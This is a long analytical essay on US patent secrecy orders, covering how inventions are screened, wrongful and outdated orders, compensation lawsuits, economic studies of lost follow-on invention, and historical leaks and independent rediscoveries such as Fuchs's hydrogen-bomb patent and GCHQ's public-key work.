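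The first check was broad. The screeners' guide, the Armed Services Patent Advisory Board's *Patent Security Category Review List* (1971), includes solar cells, with a threshold of 20% efficiency noted beside the Army's name. It also includes energy conversion systems more than "70-80%" efficient. The Federation of American Scientists asked whether publishing such technology could have harmed national security, or whether the opposite was closer to the truth. A military could use efficient solar cells on a satellite or at a remote base, but almost everyone else could use them too, and the list had no instruction to consider civilian uses. The entries show only that the agencies wanted to see these inventions, not that they ordered any of them kept secret.

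The entries on cryptography would have caught both 1978 inventions. They cover ciphers for "any and all data systems", voice scramblers, whether meant for privacy or secrecy, and every system for generating seemingly random digits. The list also includes burglar alarms and underwater breathing apparatus. Later amendments added computer systems "with artificial intelligence capability" if the application specified a military use.

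The list has some sensible exclusions. The Air Force did not want to see landing gear, and several entries apply only if the inventor mentions a military purpose. But one group near the end covers any new device or method that might have military uses and has extraordinary characteristics "beyond the general state-of-the-art". An inventor has to show that an invention is new to get a patent, so the more impressive the invention, the more likely it was to fit this category.

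The agencies were slow to update the list. A 1991 document in the Federation of American Scientists collection still gives the January 1971 edition, with five pages of revisions, as the current one. Electronics change quickly, so a threshold that covered remarkable inventions when officials wrote it may cover ordinary products twenty years later.

Whether an agency orders secrecy can also depend on what it wants to do with an invention. The House committee gave the example of ship paint. During the Second World War, the Navy developed a copper-based paint that let ships stay at sea for 18 months without losing much speed. A Navy lawyer testified in 1950 that a patent application for the paint would deserve a secrecy order, because it would reveal the whole recipe. The Navy later developed a paint that could keep hulls free of barnacles for up to five years. It wanted to sell this one, so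 it took out patents, advertised the paint and licensed it to 24 companies.

The 2012 proposal to protect "economic security" would have widened the criteria much further. It came from a congressional subcommittee that wanted to keep economically important patents from "discovery by foreign entities", according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2012). The patent office asked the public 13 questions about the proposed orders and three about the existing ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Patent Office Weighs Patent Secrecy for “Economic Security”* (2012) pointed out that applicants could already ask the office not to publish an application before granting the patent. That leaves the decision to the inventor, who usually knows more than a defence agency about whether publication would help a competitor.

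By 2012, the patent office had also spent years flagging applications for its own reasons. Under the Sensitive Application Warning System, or SAWS, examiners marked applications that might embarrass the office or attract unwelcome publicity if granted, such as claims to perpetual motion machines. Marked applications needed extra review before the office could grant a patent, and applicants were not told. Lawyers drew attention to the programme in 2014 after obtaining documents about it. The office ended it in March 2015 after concluding that it was rarely used and did little good.

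SAWS did not forbid disclosure, so it did much less harm than a secrecy order. But it ran for about two decades before most patent lawyers knew it existed. Officials who screen ideas in private can add new grounds for suspicion without anyone outside noticing.

### Orders that outlive their reasons

A secrecy order can be justified at first and become a false alarm later. In 1963, the patent office imposed one on radar-absorbing tiles that Conductron made for the F-111 military aircraft. The Air Force had classified the tiles themselves because someone might analyze them in a laboratory and learn how the aircraft responded to radar.

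By 1970 Conductron had 27,000 pounds of classified scrap. The Air Force expected its destruction to cost about $650,000. The scrap would have had to go into a blast furnace, and any that stuck to the walls would have made the furnace classified too. The Air Force declassified the tiles that September, partly because the technology had moved on, but the secrecy order on the patent application describing them remained in force until February 1975, more than four years later.

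Officials had no duty to review such orders while President Truman's emergency lasted. After it ended, the agencies had from September 1978 to March 1979 to decide which old orders they still needed. According to the House committee, the number in force had stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for the previous 20 years. The agencies renewed 3,300, so they seem to have given up about a fifth or more of their orders once they had to justify each one.

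This is probably the best available evidence of how many orders are unnecessary at any given time, though it is rough. It suggests that the recent practice of lifting fewer than 1% of orders a year is too cautious. It does not show that the original decisions were wrong, since many of the inventions had simply become old. Some old applications stayed secret even after the 1979 review, including one from 1933 that the NSA was still keeping secret in 1980.

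### The government's case

The government's strongest argument is that it rarely silences a private inventor. The patent office received about 475,233 applications in fiscal 2025, according to congressional testimony by its director, Squires (2026). Based on the reported figures for that year, it issued one new secrecy order for every 4,700 applications and one John Doe order for every 26,000.

Most orders also cover inventions that the government paid for. The Federation of American Scientists, usually a critic of the system, describes this as the government silencing itself. A contractor who designs a missile part under a classified contract already expects to keep the design secret. Counting all 6,500 or so orders in force as suppressed private ideas would therefore greatly overstate the number.

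But private inventors' share of the orders varies a lot. They received 49 of the 121 new orders in fiscal 2016, 39 of 132 in 2017 according to the Federation of American Scientists, and 43 of 85, just over half, in 2018. Their share over the three years was 39%, compared with about 12% from 2020 to 2025.

The rarity of secrecy orders also doesn't show that they are accurate. If the agencies restrict 18 private inventions in a year and 15 of them are harmless, they have made few mistakes compared with the number of applications, but most of those orders were mistakes. Rarity does show that the total harm to inventors is probably modest, though that doesn't help an inventor who is wrongly under an order.

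Inman defended the system differently, telling the House committee that the 1978 cases revealed "not a faulty law but inadequate Government attention". The NSA adopted new criteria after Davida's case, then used them to evaluate Nicolai's scrambler and requested another order that it could not sustain. Better attention might have prevented the first mistake, but in the second case the director considered the objections and still chose secrecy.

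### Why inventors seldom win compensation

An agency seldom pays for its false alarms, so it has less reason to avoid them. The House committee learned of only 29 compensation claims filed with the Defense Department since 1945, while the board that handled patents for the armed services had requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders. The department had denied ten of the claims and settled eight, five of them only after the inventor sued.

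Some large companies did well. The telephone company ITT received $1 million in 1961, plus yearly licence fees, for a radar invention that had been under a secrecy order during the war. General Electric received $1.275 million in 1977 for another. But the government had used both inventions, so most of the money was for use or patent infringement rather than for the secrecy. Both companies also had enough money to wait decades.

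Winning compensation for secrecy alone is much harder, as three court cases show. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), the inventor had found a way to hide objects from radar. The government argued that he could not sue while the secrecy order was in force, because a trial would reveal the secret. A federal appeals court disagreed and said the trial could be held in private. The ruling was important because the government could otherwise have blocked a claim by keeping the order in force.

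*Constant v. United States*, from the early 1980s, shows why the right to sue is not enough. James Constant lost because he could not prove that secrecy orders had caused him actual damage. An inventor in that position who looks for a customer faces Arrow's paradox, and he can be imprisoned if he reveals too much. He can ask for a permit to tell a particular company about the invention, but as the House committee noted, it is unclear how he could interest the company in having a permit without first telling it something.

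Defence agencies made the problem worse by holding that an inventor suffers no damage if the government was the only potential buyer and chose not to buy. On this view, an agency could suppress a purely military invention, decline to use it and owe the inventor nothing.

David Pelton Moore invented an explosive with a rubber binder, and the United Mine Workers were considering paying for its production when he applied for a patent in 1955. A secrecy order followed in March 1956 and lasted about a year. Moore testified that it "totally ended" the union's interest. He was 102 when he appeared before the committee, and he still did not know which agency had asked for the order. He was suing the government for using his invention, but not for the secrecy.

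In the most recent of the three court cases, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued in 2014 over secrecy orders that the Air Force had imposed on their invention. They sought compensation and argued that the law violated their right to free speech. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the court dismissed the constitutional argument because the orders were no longer in force, so the harm was in the past. The government settled the rest of the case in December 2015 for a small sum, $63,000.

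An agency can therefore avoid a ruling on free speech by lifting an order once the inventor sues. It may do so in good faith, because the lawsuit leads officials to review the file properly for the first time. But the inventors best placed to challenge the law then lose their standing to do so.

### A missed danger

In 1934, the physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee in London, applied for a British patent on the nuclear chain reaction. He reasoned that if a neutron striking an atom could release more than one new neutron, the reactions would multiply and might produce an explosion. Szilard wanted the patent kept secret and offered it to the War Office. In October 1935, the War Office replied that it saw no reason of its own to keep the patent secret.

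Szilard then offered the patent to the Admiralty, with help from the Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann. The Admiralty accepted it in 1936, and Britain kept it secret until 1949. If Szilard had accepted the first refusal, the basic principle of the atomic bomb would have been published before the war.

The War Office's mistake was understandable. Szilard did not know which element would sustain the reaction, and nobody discovered that uranium atoms could split until the end of 1938. To an official in 1935, the patent described a machine that nobody could build. Reviewers who judge a proposal by what people can do today will tend to miss ideas that become dangerous after someone else's discovery.

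It is hard to say how much the secrecy achieved, because once scientists knew that uranium could split, several groups saw the possibility of a chain reaction within months, without Szilard's patent. Still, the case is a good argument for letting a second office review an idea that the first has cleared. That is also the main justification for letting one agency order secrecy over the others' objections.

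### What different rules would do

A made-up example shows the downside of that protection. Suppose a review body receives 1,000 submissions, of which 20 are dangerous. Each reviewer catches 90% of the dangerous ideas and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, and the reviewers make their mistakes independently. Real reviewers may be much better or worse.

| Rule for restricting an idea | Dangerous ideas restricted (of 20) | Harmless ideas restricted (of 980) |
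|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 18 | 49 |
| Any one of four can restrict | about 20 | about 182 |
| Two reviewers must both agree | about 16 | about 2 |
| At least two of four must agree | about 20 | about 14 |

Even the single reviewer, who is right at least 90% of the time about either kind of idea, restricts more harmless ideas than dangerous ones because far more of the submissions are harmless. If only two of the 1,000 submissions were dangerous, the same reviewer would restrict about 50 harmless ideas to catch them.

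When any one of four reviewers can restrict an idea, a dangerous one gets through only if all four miss it, which has a probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. But at least one reviewer objects to about 19% of the harmless ideas, as with the four wartime agencies. Compared with a single reviewer, this rule catches two more dangerous ideas and restricts 133 more harmless ones, so it is worth adopting only if missing one dangerous idea is at least as bad as about 66 false alarms.

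Requiring two reviewers to agree before restricting an idea has the opposite effect. It frees about 47 harmless ideas that a single reviewer would have restricted, but lets through roughly two more dangerous ones. That is worthwhile if a missed danger is less than about 26 times as bad as a false alarm, which might be true of a slightly better drone but obviously isn't true of a method of making a pandemic virus.

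The last rule does better than a single reviewer on both counts, but it takes four times as much expert labour and lets four people know the secret instead of one. It would also have cleared Nicolai's scrambler if Inman had simply counted the three directorates' opinions, since only one wanted an order.

In practice, reviewers would make some of the same mistakes. Four Army evaluators who had never heard of Shamir's lectures would probably all have restricted his method. A review body would gain more from adding one person who knew the field, or from talking briefly with the inventor, than from adding a fifth reader with the same gaps in knowledge.

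### Why the true error rates are unknown

To replace the made-up numbers with real ones, someone would need to know which restricted ideas were harmless and which cleared ideas were dangerous. The restricted ideas are secret, and the dangerous cleared ones are hard to identify because they are mixed in with hundreds of thousands of ordinary patent applications a year and people who misuse a published patent have no reason to report it to the patent office.

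A secrecy order that an agency later lifts may have been a mistake, or it may have been right until the technology became common. The patent office's yearly statistics count the lifted orders but do not give the agencies' reasons for lifting them. As of 1980, no court had reviewed whether any secrecy order was appropriate.

The public cases are also a poor sample. The best-known false alarms involved cryptographers, partly because they worked in universities and knew reporters, and perhaps partly because the NSA was unusually anxious about their field. Three bad orders and a shortage of other examples don't show whether most orders are sound.

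The House committee asked the patent office to give Congress a full annual report, including an account of how well the agencies reviewed applications. A better test would be to give independent experts with security clearances a random sample of old files, with the agency's decisions hidden. The sample would have to include both cleared and restricted applications. Outsiders can already read the formerly secret applications that become patents, but very few exist. The Federation of American Scientists lists six from fiscal 2014 and three from fiscal 2015, and officials had decided all nine inventions were safe to release.

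## What did secrecy orders do to invention?

Secrecy orders seem to have driven some firms, especially small ones, out of the fields the orders covered, and to have prevented a few years' worth of improvements on the secret inventions. The best evidence comes from the Second World War, because the US patent office ordered thousands of applications secret and then released nearly all of them on one day. Gross used that release to estimate effects that are normally hidden.

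### A natural experiment

Economists usually measure how much other inventors built on a patent by counting its citations, the references to it in later patents. Simply comparing citations of secret and ordinary patents would be misleading, because the wartime reviewers had picked out important inventions. Once the secret patents became public, they received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year, which would suggest that secrecy had helped.

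The mass release of 30 November 1945 offers a way round this problem. Because nearly all the orders ended together, how long an invention stayed secret depended mostly on when its inventor had applied. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, and one from the spring of 1945 for only a few months. Secrecy added about two and a half years to the time a 1940 application took to become a patent, but made no clear difference for applications from 1944 or 1945.

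Gross therefore compared secret patents with other patents from the same field and year, and tested whether the early secret patents did worse in this comparison than the late ones. This is a natural experiment because the end of the war, not the quality of the inventions, determined how long they stayed secret.

The method would fail if the reviewers had become choosier over time, since the patents made secret later would then have covered better inventions. Gross found little sign of this. Reviewers imposed orders on about 25% of the applications they considered in 1941 and about 40% in 1945, so they may even have become less choosy. One reviewer at the War Production Board described using two criteria, neither of which concerned what civilians would lose: whether the invention had a direct bearing on the war effort, and whether the information could help the enemy.

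Gross searched the archives of three wartime agencies and found 8,475 secret applications, about three quarters of the likely total. Of these, 6,353 had become patents by 1979. Two applications on cryptography stayed secret until 2000. The secret applications that Gross could not find are mixed in with the ordinary patents, which would make any effect of secrecy look slightly smaller than it was.

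The archives also list applications that reviewers considered but did not restrict, 13,131 of which became patents. These patents serve as a check, because an effect caused by secrecy should not appear in them.

Gross excluded Manhattan Project patents. The government exempted them from the mass release, and they typically took more than ten years to issue.

### Firms that left the field

To study the effect on firms, Gross looked at patent owners that had patented in a field before the war and received at least one secrecy order in it during the war. The table shows how secrecy changed an owner's chance of patenting in that field again. The figures are percentage-point differences between an owner whose wartime applications in the field all became secret and one that had almost none restricted.

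| Patent owners | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| Government research contractors | +12* | +9* | +3* |
| Others | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| Fewer than 20 pre-war patents | −67 | −65 | −40 |
| 20 or more pre-war patents | −22* | −18* | −18* |

*Too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

These effects were large and lasted up to 15 years after the orders ended. Most of the harm was to owners that had more than three quarters of their applications in a field restricted. Owners with between a quarter and three quarters restricted were only about 10 percentage points less likely to return to the field than owners with less than a quarter restricted.

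Gross suggests that changing research direction is expensive, so a firm that has moved its researchers from radar to refrigerators cannot easily move them back, even if the government no longer objects to the work. Under the 1951 Act, a firm that returned to a sensitive field could also receive another secrecy order.

Secrecy also made some owners less likely to patent in any field. The effect was largest for those that had worked in only one field before the war, at 61 points in the late 1940s and 85 in the early 1950s. These figures are somewhat doubtful because, in one version of the analysis, the heavily restricted owners in this group were already patenting much less in the late 1930s, before any orders.

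The results for small firms in general call for similar caution. A firm whose only wartime application received an order counts as 100% restricted, while a firm that received one order for 20 applications counts as 5% restricted. The first firm may already have been winding down its research. Secrecy probably did push small firms out, but the table may overstate the effect.

It is also unclear whether these firms invented less or just patented less. Gross favours the first explanation because the small firms changed most, although large firms are generally quicker to replace patents with trade secrets. This inference is reasonable but indirect.

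At the August 1945 meeting that agreed on the mass release, representatives of several agencies feared that peacetime secrecy orders would slow technological progress and drive invention underground. If inventors avoid secrecy orders by not applying for patents, the government loses its chance to review their ideas, including the dangerous ones.

### The missing improvements

Secrecy also affected people who never received an order, because they could not build on inventions they did not know about. Among patents whose owners were not government research contractors, secret patents from 1940 were about 6 percentage points less likely than comparable patents to receive any citation by 1979. Secret patents from 1945 were about 6 points more likely to receive one, as one would expect of important inventions kept secret only briefly. The difference between the two years is 13 points. Relative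 to comparable patents, secret patents from 1945 also received about 1.7 times as many citations as those from 1940.

The checks mostly support the idea that secrecy caused this. Patents that reviewers considered but did not restrict show no such pattern. Firms' citations of their own secret patents don't show it either, which makes sense because a firm already knew about its own inventions.

Secret patents from 1945 did better than those from 1940 at attracting citations from inventions filed three years later (by 23 points) and four years later (by 19 points). There was no clear difference in citations from inventions filed ten or more years later. Inventors seem never to have made some of the improvements that would normally have followed the secret work within a few years, though they had not permanently forgotten the work itself.

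American patents did not list citations until February 1947, so citation counts miss some early follow-on work. Gross therefore also tracked new words in patent titles. Words that first appeared in secret patents from 1940 spread less than other new words, but those from 1943 and 1944 did not. This pattern matches the citation results, although fewer than 100 of the new words came from secret patents.

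It is harder to say whether the country ended up with less technology overall. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war. Patenting in those fields dipped from 1946 to 1948, but the end of wartime research could explain that. Inventors who left one field may also have done useful work in another.

### Du Pont and National Cash Register

A secrecy order could also keep a finished product off the market. Gross tested this with the product catalogues of Du Pont, which had more secrecy orders than any other American chemical manufacturer. He counted how many of 572 chemical terms appeared in each catalogue. The terms had all first appeared in patent titles from 1940 to 1945, whether or not the patents were Du Pont's.

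| Catalogue | Terms from secret patents (of 45) | Other terms (of 527) |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2 | 40 |
| 1944 | 0 | 50 |
| 1946 | 1 | 59 |
| 1949 | 3 | 61 |
| 1955–56 | 6 | 81 |

In 1944 the catalogue contained about 9% of the other terms but none of those from secret patents. By 1955 the two shares were nearly equal, at 15% and 13%, so secrecy seems to have delayed these products by a few years rather than stopping them.

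The numbers are very small, though. If terms from secret patents had been as common as the other terms in 1944, there would have been about a 1% chance of all 45 being missing. But they were already rarer in 1938, before the orders began, and at the 1938 rate the chance would have been about 13%. The result also comes mainly from other companies' patents, so Du Pont may have been unable to buy or license their inventions rather than holding back its own. Even if secrecy did delay these chemicals, customers may have found substitutes.

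Secrecy also threatened companies' commercial interests, as when National Cash Register stood to lose British patent rights. Gross does not say which invention was involved, but the company had several secret patent applications for electronic equipment. The Navy memo *Secrecy Order on Patent Applications 15 June 1945* (Rose, 1945) proposed lifting the orders on some of them, including one for a ring of electron tubes for counting.

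Other companies had similar worries. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, reported that its contractors feared foreign firms would reach world markets first.

### Why large firms and contractors suffered less

In Gross's data, secrecy had no detectable effect on later citations of government research contractors' patents. These contractors could show their secret inventions to their customer, the government, and ask for permission to tell suppliers. NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019), a summary from an American economic research organisation, explains that the government sometimes let contractors share secret work to help them fulfil their contracts. Their inventions therefore reached some of the people most able to improve them.

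Large firms could more easily move researchers to another field, and many could protect an invention without a patent. Some may even have gained from secrecy. Gross points out that under secrecy an established company can't see its rivals' work, but its rivals also can't build on that work and later compete with the company. A small firm with one product and no government contract had few of these advantages.

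These two explanations are hard to separate because many of the contractors were large companies such as General Electric and Westinghouse. Secrecy did the most harm when it cut an invention off from everyone who could use it. Contractors owned roughly 60% to 80% of the secret patents in most of the war years, so the loss of later citations applies to a minority of those patents. Gross found no clear loss when contractors were included.

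### Did the secrets stay out of print?

Gross also tested whether the orders kept inventions secret. He took 1,143 new words from the titles of patents filed between 1940 and 1945 and measured how often they appeared each year from 1935 to 1955, both in the full text of non-secret patents and in Google's collection of scanned books. Before 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than the other new words, allowing for their usual frequency. In 1945 their use jumped and stayed high. In books, they gained about 0.4 uses per million words more than the others did, a large increase given that the average new word appeared only about 0.2 times per million.

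This is consistent with secrecy orders having kept the inventions out of public view. But the government was also classifying its own research during the war, and the test cannot separate the effects of the two policies. Contractors working on radar would have kept much of their work secret even if the patent office had sent them no order.

Some of the words would also have become more common after the war even if the secrecy orders had stayed in place. Gross gives "fission", "radar" and "penicillin" as examples of words from secret patents. But the government kept most of its nuclear patents secret after 1945, so the end of secrecy orders cannot explain much of the rise of "fission". The atomic bombs dropped that August explain it much better. Words from patents that reviewers had considered but not restricted did not jump in books, which supports Gross's case. However, those words did become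 more common in the text of patents.

How often a word appears in print is also a poor guide to whether a secret is safe. Alexander Fleming had described penicillin in print in 1929, so a secrecy order could hide a way of manufacturing it but not its existence. A count of published words also can't detect a spy or a foreign engineer who had the same idea. The test is good evidence that secret inventions received little public discussion during the war, but much weaker evidence that America's enemies did not know about them.

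### Secrecy orders from 1982 to 2000

In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) also found a substantial loss of follow-on invention under more recent secrecy orders. They identified 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 whose secrecy orders the government later lifted. They compared secrecy with ordinary publication, whereas Gross compared longer periods of secrecy with shorter ones.

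Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so De Rassenfosse and colleagues counted citations of the older, public patents on which secret inventions had built. Suppose a secret patent for a radar antenna improves on an older, public one. Other inventors can still cite the older patent, but if the secret antenna would have opened up a new line of work, fewer of them will have reason to.

They matched each of these with older patents that similar public inventions had built on. The matched patents were from the same field and year and had the same number of citations up to the year of the secrecy order, so both groups had seemed equally promising. The main comparison covers orders that lasted at least three years, because at the time the office published patents only when it granted them, typically about two years after filing. This left 505 older patents that led to secret inventions and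 1,244 that led to public ones.

While the orders were in force, the first group received an average of 2.3 new citations each and the second group 3.7. The estimated loss is about 40% after adjusting for other differences, or 29% using a statistical method better suited to counts, so "about a third" is a fair summary. The gap was still growing five years after the secret patents came out.

As expected, secrecy orders that lasted less than a year had no detectable effect, because those patents would not have been public yet anyway. The loss appears both in citation counts and in counts of patents with similar text.

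The fall in citations suggests that people invented less, though nobody can count the inventions that firms kept to themselves. If inventors had instead kept making improvements but stopped patenting them, or received secrecy orders of their own, citations by defence contractors would probably have fallen the most. They fell by about 27% of their average, while citations by everyone else fell by about 72%. Citations also fell in fields where nobody in the sample had received an order.

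There was a large loss of citations from organisations more than 1,000 kilometres from the older patent's owner, but no clear loss from those within 500 kilometres. This is probably because inventors near each other share knowledge in other ways, while distant ones depend more on what is published.

The study's findings therefore largely match Gross's, and its peacetime setting makes it less likely that the wartime losses were just a product of the war. Its main weakness is that it includes only orders the government eventually lifted, which lasted about four years on average, so the effect of orders in force for decades could be quite different. The agencies may also have kept an invention secret for longer because of something the matching did not account for, such as a narrow military use that few later inventors would have built on anyway.

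### From wartime firms to today's researchers

The firms in these studies wanted to sell products, and a secrecy order took away both their patent and their customers. A researcher with a high-risk AI safety proposal may not want a patent, and would be more likely to lose a publication, credit for the idea or the chance to influence other people's work. Those losses might be enough to make researchers change topic, but the 27-point fall in Gross's table is not a good estimate of how many would.

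The loss of follow-on work probably carries over better, because it depends on other people not seeing an idea, regardless of what its owner wanted from it. Some related evidence comes from a US law that began to require earlier publication of most ordinary patent applications in 2000. A study published by CEPR, a network of economists, found that patenting and research spending rose, although 26 Nobel laureates had warned that the law would discourage invention. But the law changed only when people could read an application, while a secrecy order also stops the inventor from talking about the invention. De Rassenfosse and colleagues could not separate the effect of hiding the application from the effect of silencing the inventor, and they caution that their results may not apply to people who choose secrecy.

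A bigger difficulty is that both studies count every missing improvement as a loss and put no value on the harm that secrecy prevented. Counting a missing improvement as a loss is correct for a radar antenna that would also have helped airliners, but not for a nerve agent, where preventing improvements would be the purpose of the order.

Whether secrecy orders are worthwhile overall depends on the average loss of invention per order (*C*), the share of restricted ideas that would really have caused harm (*q*), and the average harm that secrecy prevents in those cases (*H*). The orders are worthwhile if *q* × *H* is greater than *C*. For example, if one restricted idea in ten is dangerous, keeping it secret has to prevent harm more than ten times as large as the average loss per order.

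These studies show that *C* is well above zero, though they measure it in citations rather than money or lives. They do not estimate *q*, which depends on how well the reviewers choose, or *H*, which is zero for any secret that an enemy learned anyway.

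## How do vetted secrets get out?

Secrecy prevents harm only while it keeps an idea from the people who would misuse it. Insiders may pass the idea on or lose a document describing it, and outsiders may piece it together from published facts or think of it independently. Many of the best-documented cases involve nuclear weapons and codes, which governments tried especially hard to keep secret.

### A spy among the inventors

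In the spring of 1946, the mathematician John von Neumann and the physicist Klaus Fuchs applied for a secret patent on a way to ignite a hydrogen bomb. They filed it at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the first atomic bombs. Nobody at the laboratory knew that Fuchs was passing secrets to the Soviet Union.

*The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) places Fuchs at a secret Los Alamos conference that April, where physicists reviewed the latest work on the weapon. According to *John von Neumann and Klaus Fuchs* (Bernstein, 2010), he and von Neumann tried to explain their invention to people there, but nobody seemed interested. Fuchs returned to Britain in June, and in March 1948 he gave the design to his Soviet contact in London. Stricter limits on who could read the application would not have stopped him, because he was one of the inventors.

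The design depended on an older American plan for a hydrogen bomb, in which fusion would start in one place and spread through the rest of the fuel. Later work showed that the fusion would not spread, so the design would not have produced a working bomb. Historians disagree about whether the leak helped the Soviet Union in other ways.

Bernstein thinks the leak of the American design had no effect. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet bomb project, let very few scientists see stolen material, and the physicist who summarised this design did not really understand it. Soviet scientists grasped its main idea only in 1954, while designing their own hydrogen bomb. Soviet secrecy may therefore have limited the damage from the leak.

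In *The Spy, the Human Computer, and the H-bomb* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein thinks the leak mattered more. In Soviet documents that Russia has since published, one physicist predicted that the material would shorten the work on a "superbomb". The project's leaders then used it to propose a full hydrogen bomb programme. This was in 1948, more than a year before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.

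Wellerstein's view seems more convincing, because the Soviet leaders acted on the material even though they did not fully understand it. But scientists who answered to Beria had good reason to praise intelligence he sent them. Fuchs had also told the Soviet Union in 1945 that the Americans were working on a hydrogen bomb. If Wellerstein is right, much of the harm came from showing that American scientists took the weapon seriously, and cutting the technical details from the application would not have prevented that harm.

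When two governments share a secret, either can make it public. Russia published the text of the application in 2009, but the United States still kept the application classified in 2013.

Historians had long known that Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, like Fuchs, spied at Los Alamos. They identified a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, only in September 2019, according to the laboratory's *Oscar Seborer*. If it can take more than 70 years to find a spy at such a closely studied laboratory, other organisations have probably had leaks that nobody has noticed.

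Insiders can also lose secrets by accident. *John Wheeler's H-bomb blues* (Wellerstein, 2019) recounts how the physicist John Wheeler took a classified paper on the hydrogen bomb aboard a night train to Washington in January 1953 and lost it. Background checks may catch spies, but they do not prevent accidents by loyal scientists.

### The atomic patent files

The application by von Neumann and Fuchs was part of a large effort to patent the whole atomic bomb project in secret. That effort grew partly out of a problem with two French applications, in which the physicists Frédéric Joliot and Hans von Halban were trying to patent a nuclear reactor. Vannevar Bush, the wartime research chief, wrote to the commissioner of patents about the applications in March 1942.

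Wellerstein explains Bush's dilemma in *This Week in Nuclear History*. Granting the patents would publish the idea of a reactor and give foreigners a claim to it, while disputing them might mean discussing atomic energy in court. The patent commissioner suggested using the wartime secrecy law, so the patent office put the applications under secrecy orders and stopped processing them. Bush then began considering hiring a full-time patent censor.

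That summer President Roosevelt ordered officials to control as much of the bomb project as possible through patents. Bush did not want individual scientists, companies or foreign governments to decide who could use the inventions. Leo Szilard, who had tried to use his reactor patents to gain influence over the project, had to sign them over or leave. Wellerstein's *Patenting the bomb* (2008) calls the programme an improvised attempt at legal control, made when no other law covered the new technology.

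Officials had to collect information on all the project's inventions before they could patent them. According to the official history by the Manhattan District (1946), the Army organisation that ran the project, the District's patent division had recorded 5,600 inventions by the end of 1946 and approved 2,100 for filing. The division reviewed thousands of technical reports and more than 6,000 laboratory notebooks. It kept indexes by subject, inventor and contractor, and a master chart of the process "from the raw ore as mined to the atomic bomb".

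The same files would have been extremely useful to a spy. Elsewhere in the project, officials tried to limit people to the information they needed, and scientists used code names even for common materials. But the patent applications described the inventions in terms any engineer could understand, as Wellerstein told WVIA's *The Rush to Patent the Atomic Bomb* (2008). A spy in one laboratory might learn how to make one component, and could use the central indexes to find descriptions of the others.

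The division's local offices generally saw only the inventions in their own area, and the patent office kept the most secret applications in separate safes. For "super" secret cases, only five people in the division could handle an application: the head of the local group, one assistant, the chief patent adviser, his deputy and the head of the relevant technical section. This limit was sensible, but it did not apply to the inventors, who already knew the secret.

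Some people also worried that a spy could learn from the patent office without stealing anything. Outsiders who applied for patents on related subjects got a notice that their applications were now secret. A spy could have submitted several ideas and seen which ones drew a notice, just as a foreign physicist might learn something from a sudden shortage of papers on uranium. Apparently no spy tried this, but it would work against any review body that visibly treats dangerous ideas differently from harmless ones.

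Wellerstein concluded that the patents had basically no effect on the course of history. Nobody is known to have stolen from the files, so the danger of collecting so many secrets in one place remained theoretical. *Patent Collection* (Carr, 2021) describes how archivists at Los Alamos digitised 25 early weapons patents and their supporting papers, more than 5,300 documents in all, most of them still classified. Weapons researchers can now search them on a classified system, which makes the patents much more useful to the laboratory but would also make them easier for an intruder to copy.

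### Public-key cryptography

Even perfect secrecy does not stop someone else from having the same idea. GCHQ, the British codebreaking agency, kept the idea of public-key cryptography secret from 1970 to 1997, but outside researchers came up with it independently in 1976.

With older ciphers, two people needed to share a secret key before they could exchange messages, which often meant sending it by courier. Public-key methods removed this need. In one of them, two people can agree on a key while an eavesdropper listens to everything they say. Here is an example with very small numbers:

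1. They openly agree to use the numbers 23 and 5.
2. The first person secretly chooses 7, and sends the remainder when 5⁷ is divided by 23, which is 17.
3. The second secretly chooses 3, and sends the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23, which is 10.
4. The first raises 10 to the 7th power and the second raises 17 to the 3rd. When they divide by 23, both get a remainder of 14, which becomes their key.

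The eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 17 and 10, but needs one of the secret numbers to find the key. In this example, anyone could find a secret number by trying every possibility. With well-chosen numbers hundreds of digits long, there was no known practical way to find one on an ordinary computer.

Three GCHQ employees reached the main ideas first:

| Idea | Secretly at GCHQ | Openly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
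| Encryption without a shared secret key | James Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| The RSA cipher, in a close variant | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| The key exchange described above | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman did not know about the British work, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. GCHQ announced its claim only in 1997. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that the agency began to publish six papers written between 1970 and 1987 that December, and that Diffie accepted that GCHQ had invented the idea in parallel. GCHQ later released two more of Ellis's papers from 1970, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography*.

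The secret did not last long because the method needed no special equipment or stolen data, and more people outside government were starting to need secure communications. The open researchers also saw uses that GCHQ had missed. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, an article on Schneier's website, argues that the British did not see their method as a solution to key distribution and never thought of digital signatures. A digital signature lets someone prove that they approved a message, which people doing business with strangers need more than an army does.

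GCHQ may have gained something from its few years' lead, but the method was public by 1977, and continued silence could hide only that GCHQ had already known about it. Hiding that may have had some value to a spy agency, but the secrecy denied the three inventors public credit for another 20 years.

Nuclear reactors followed a similar pattern. The French physicists described one in their 1939 patent applications, before Enrico Fermi and Szilard filed the main American application in 1944. Britain granted the French patents in 1948, while the American one stayed secret until 1955. But the French version gave away much less, since discovering the basic idea of a secret invention does not always mean discovering how to make it work. In 1959 a US court rejected the French applications because they did not explain well enough how to build a working reactor.

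### The *Progressive* case

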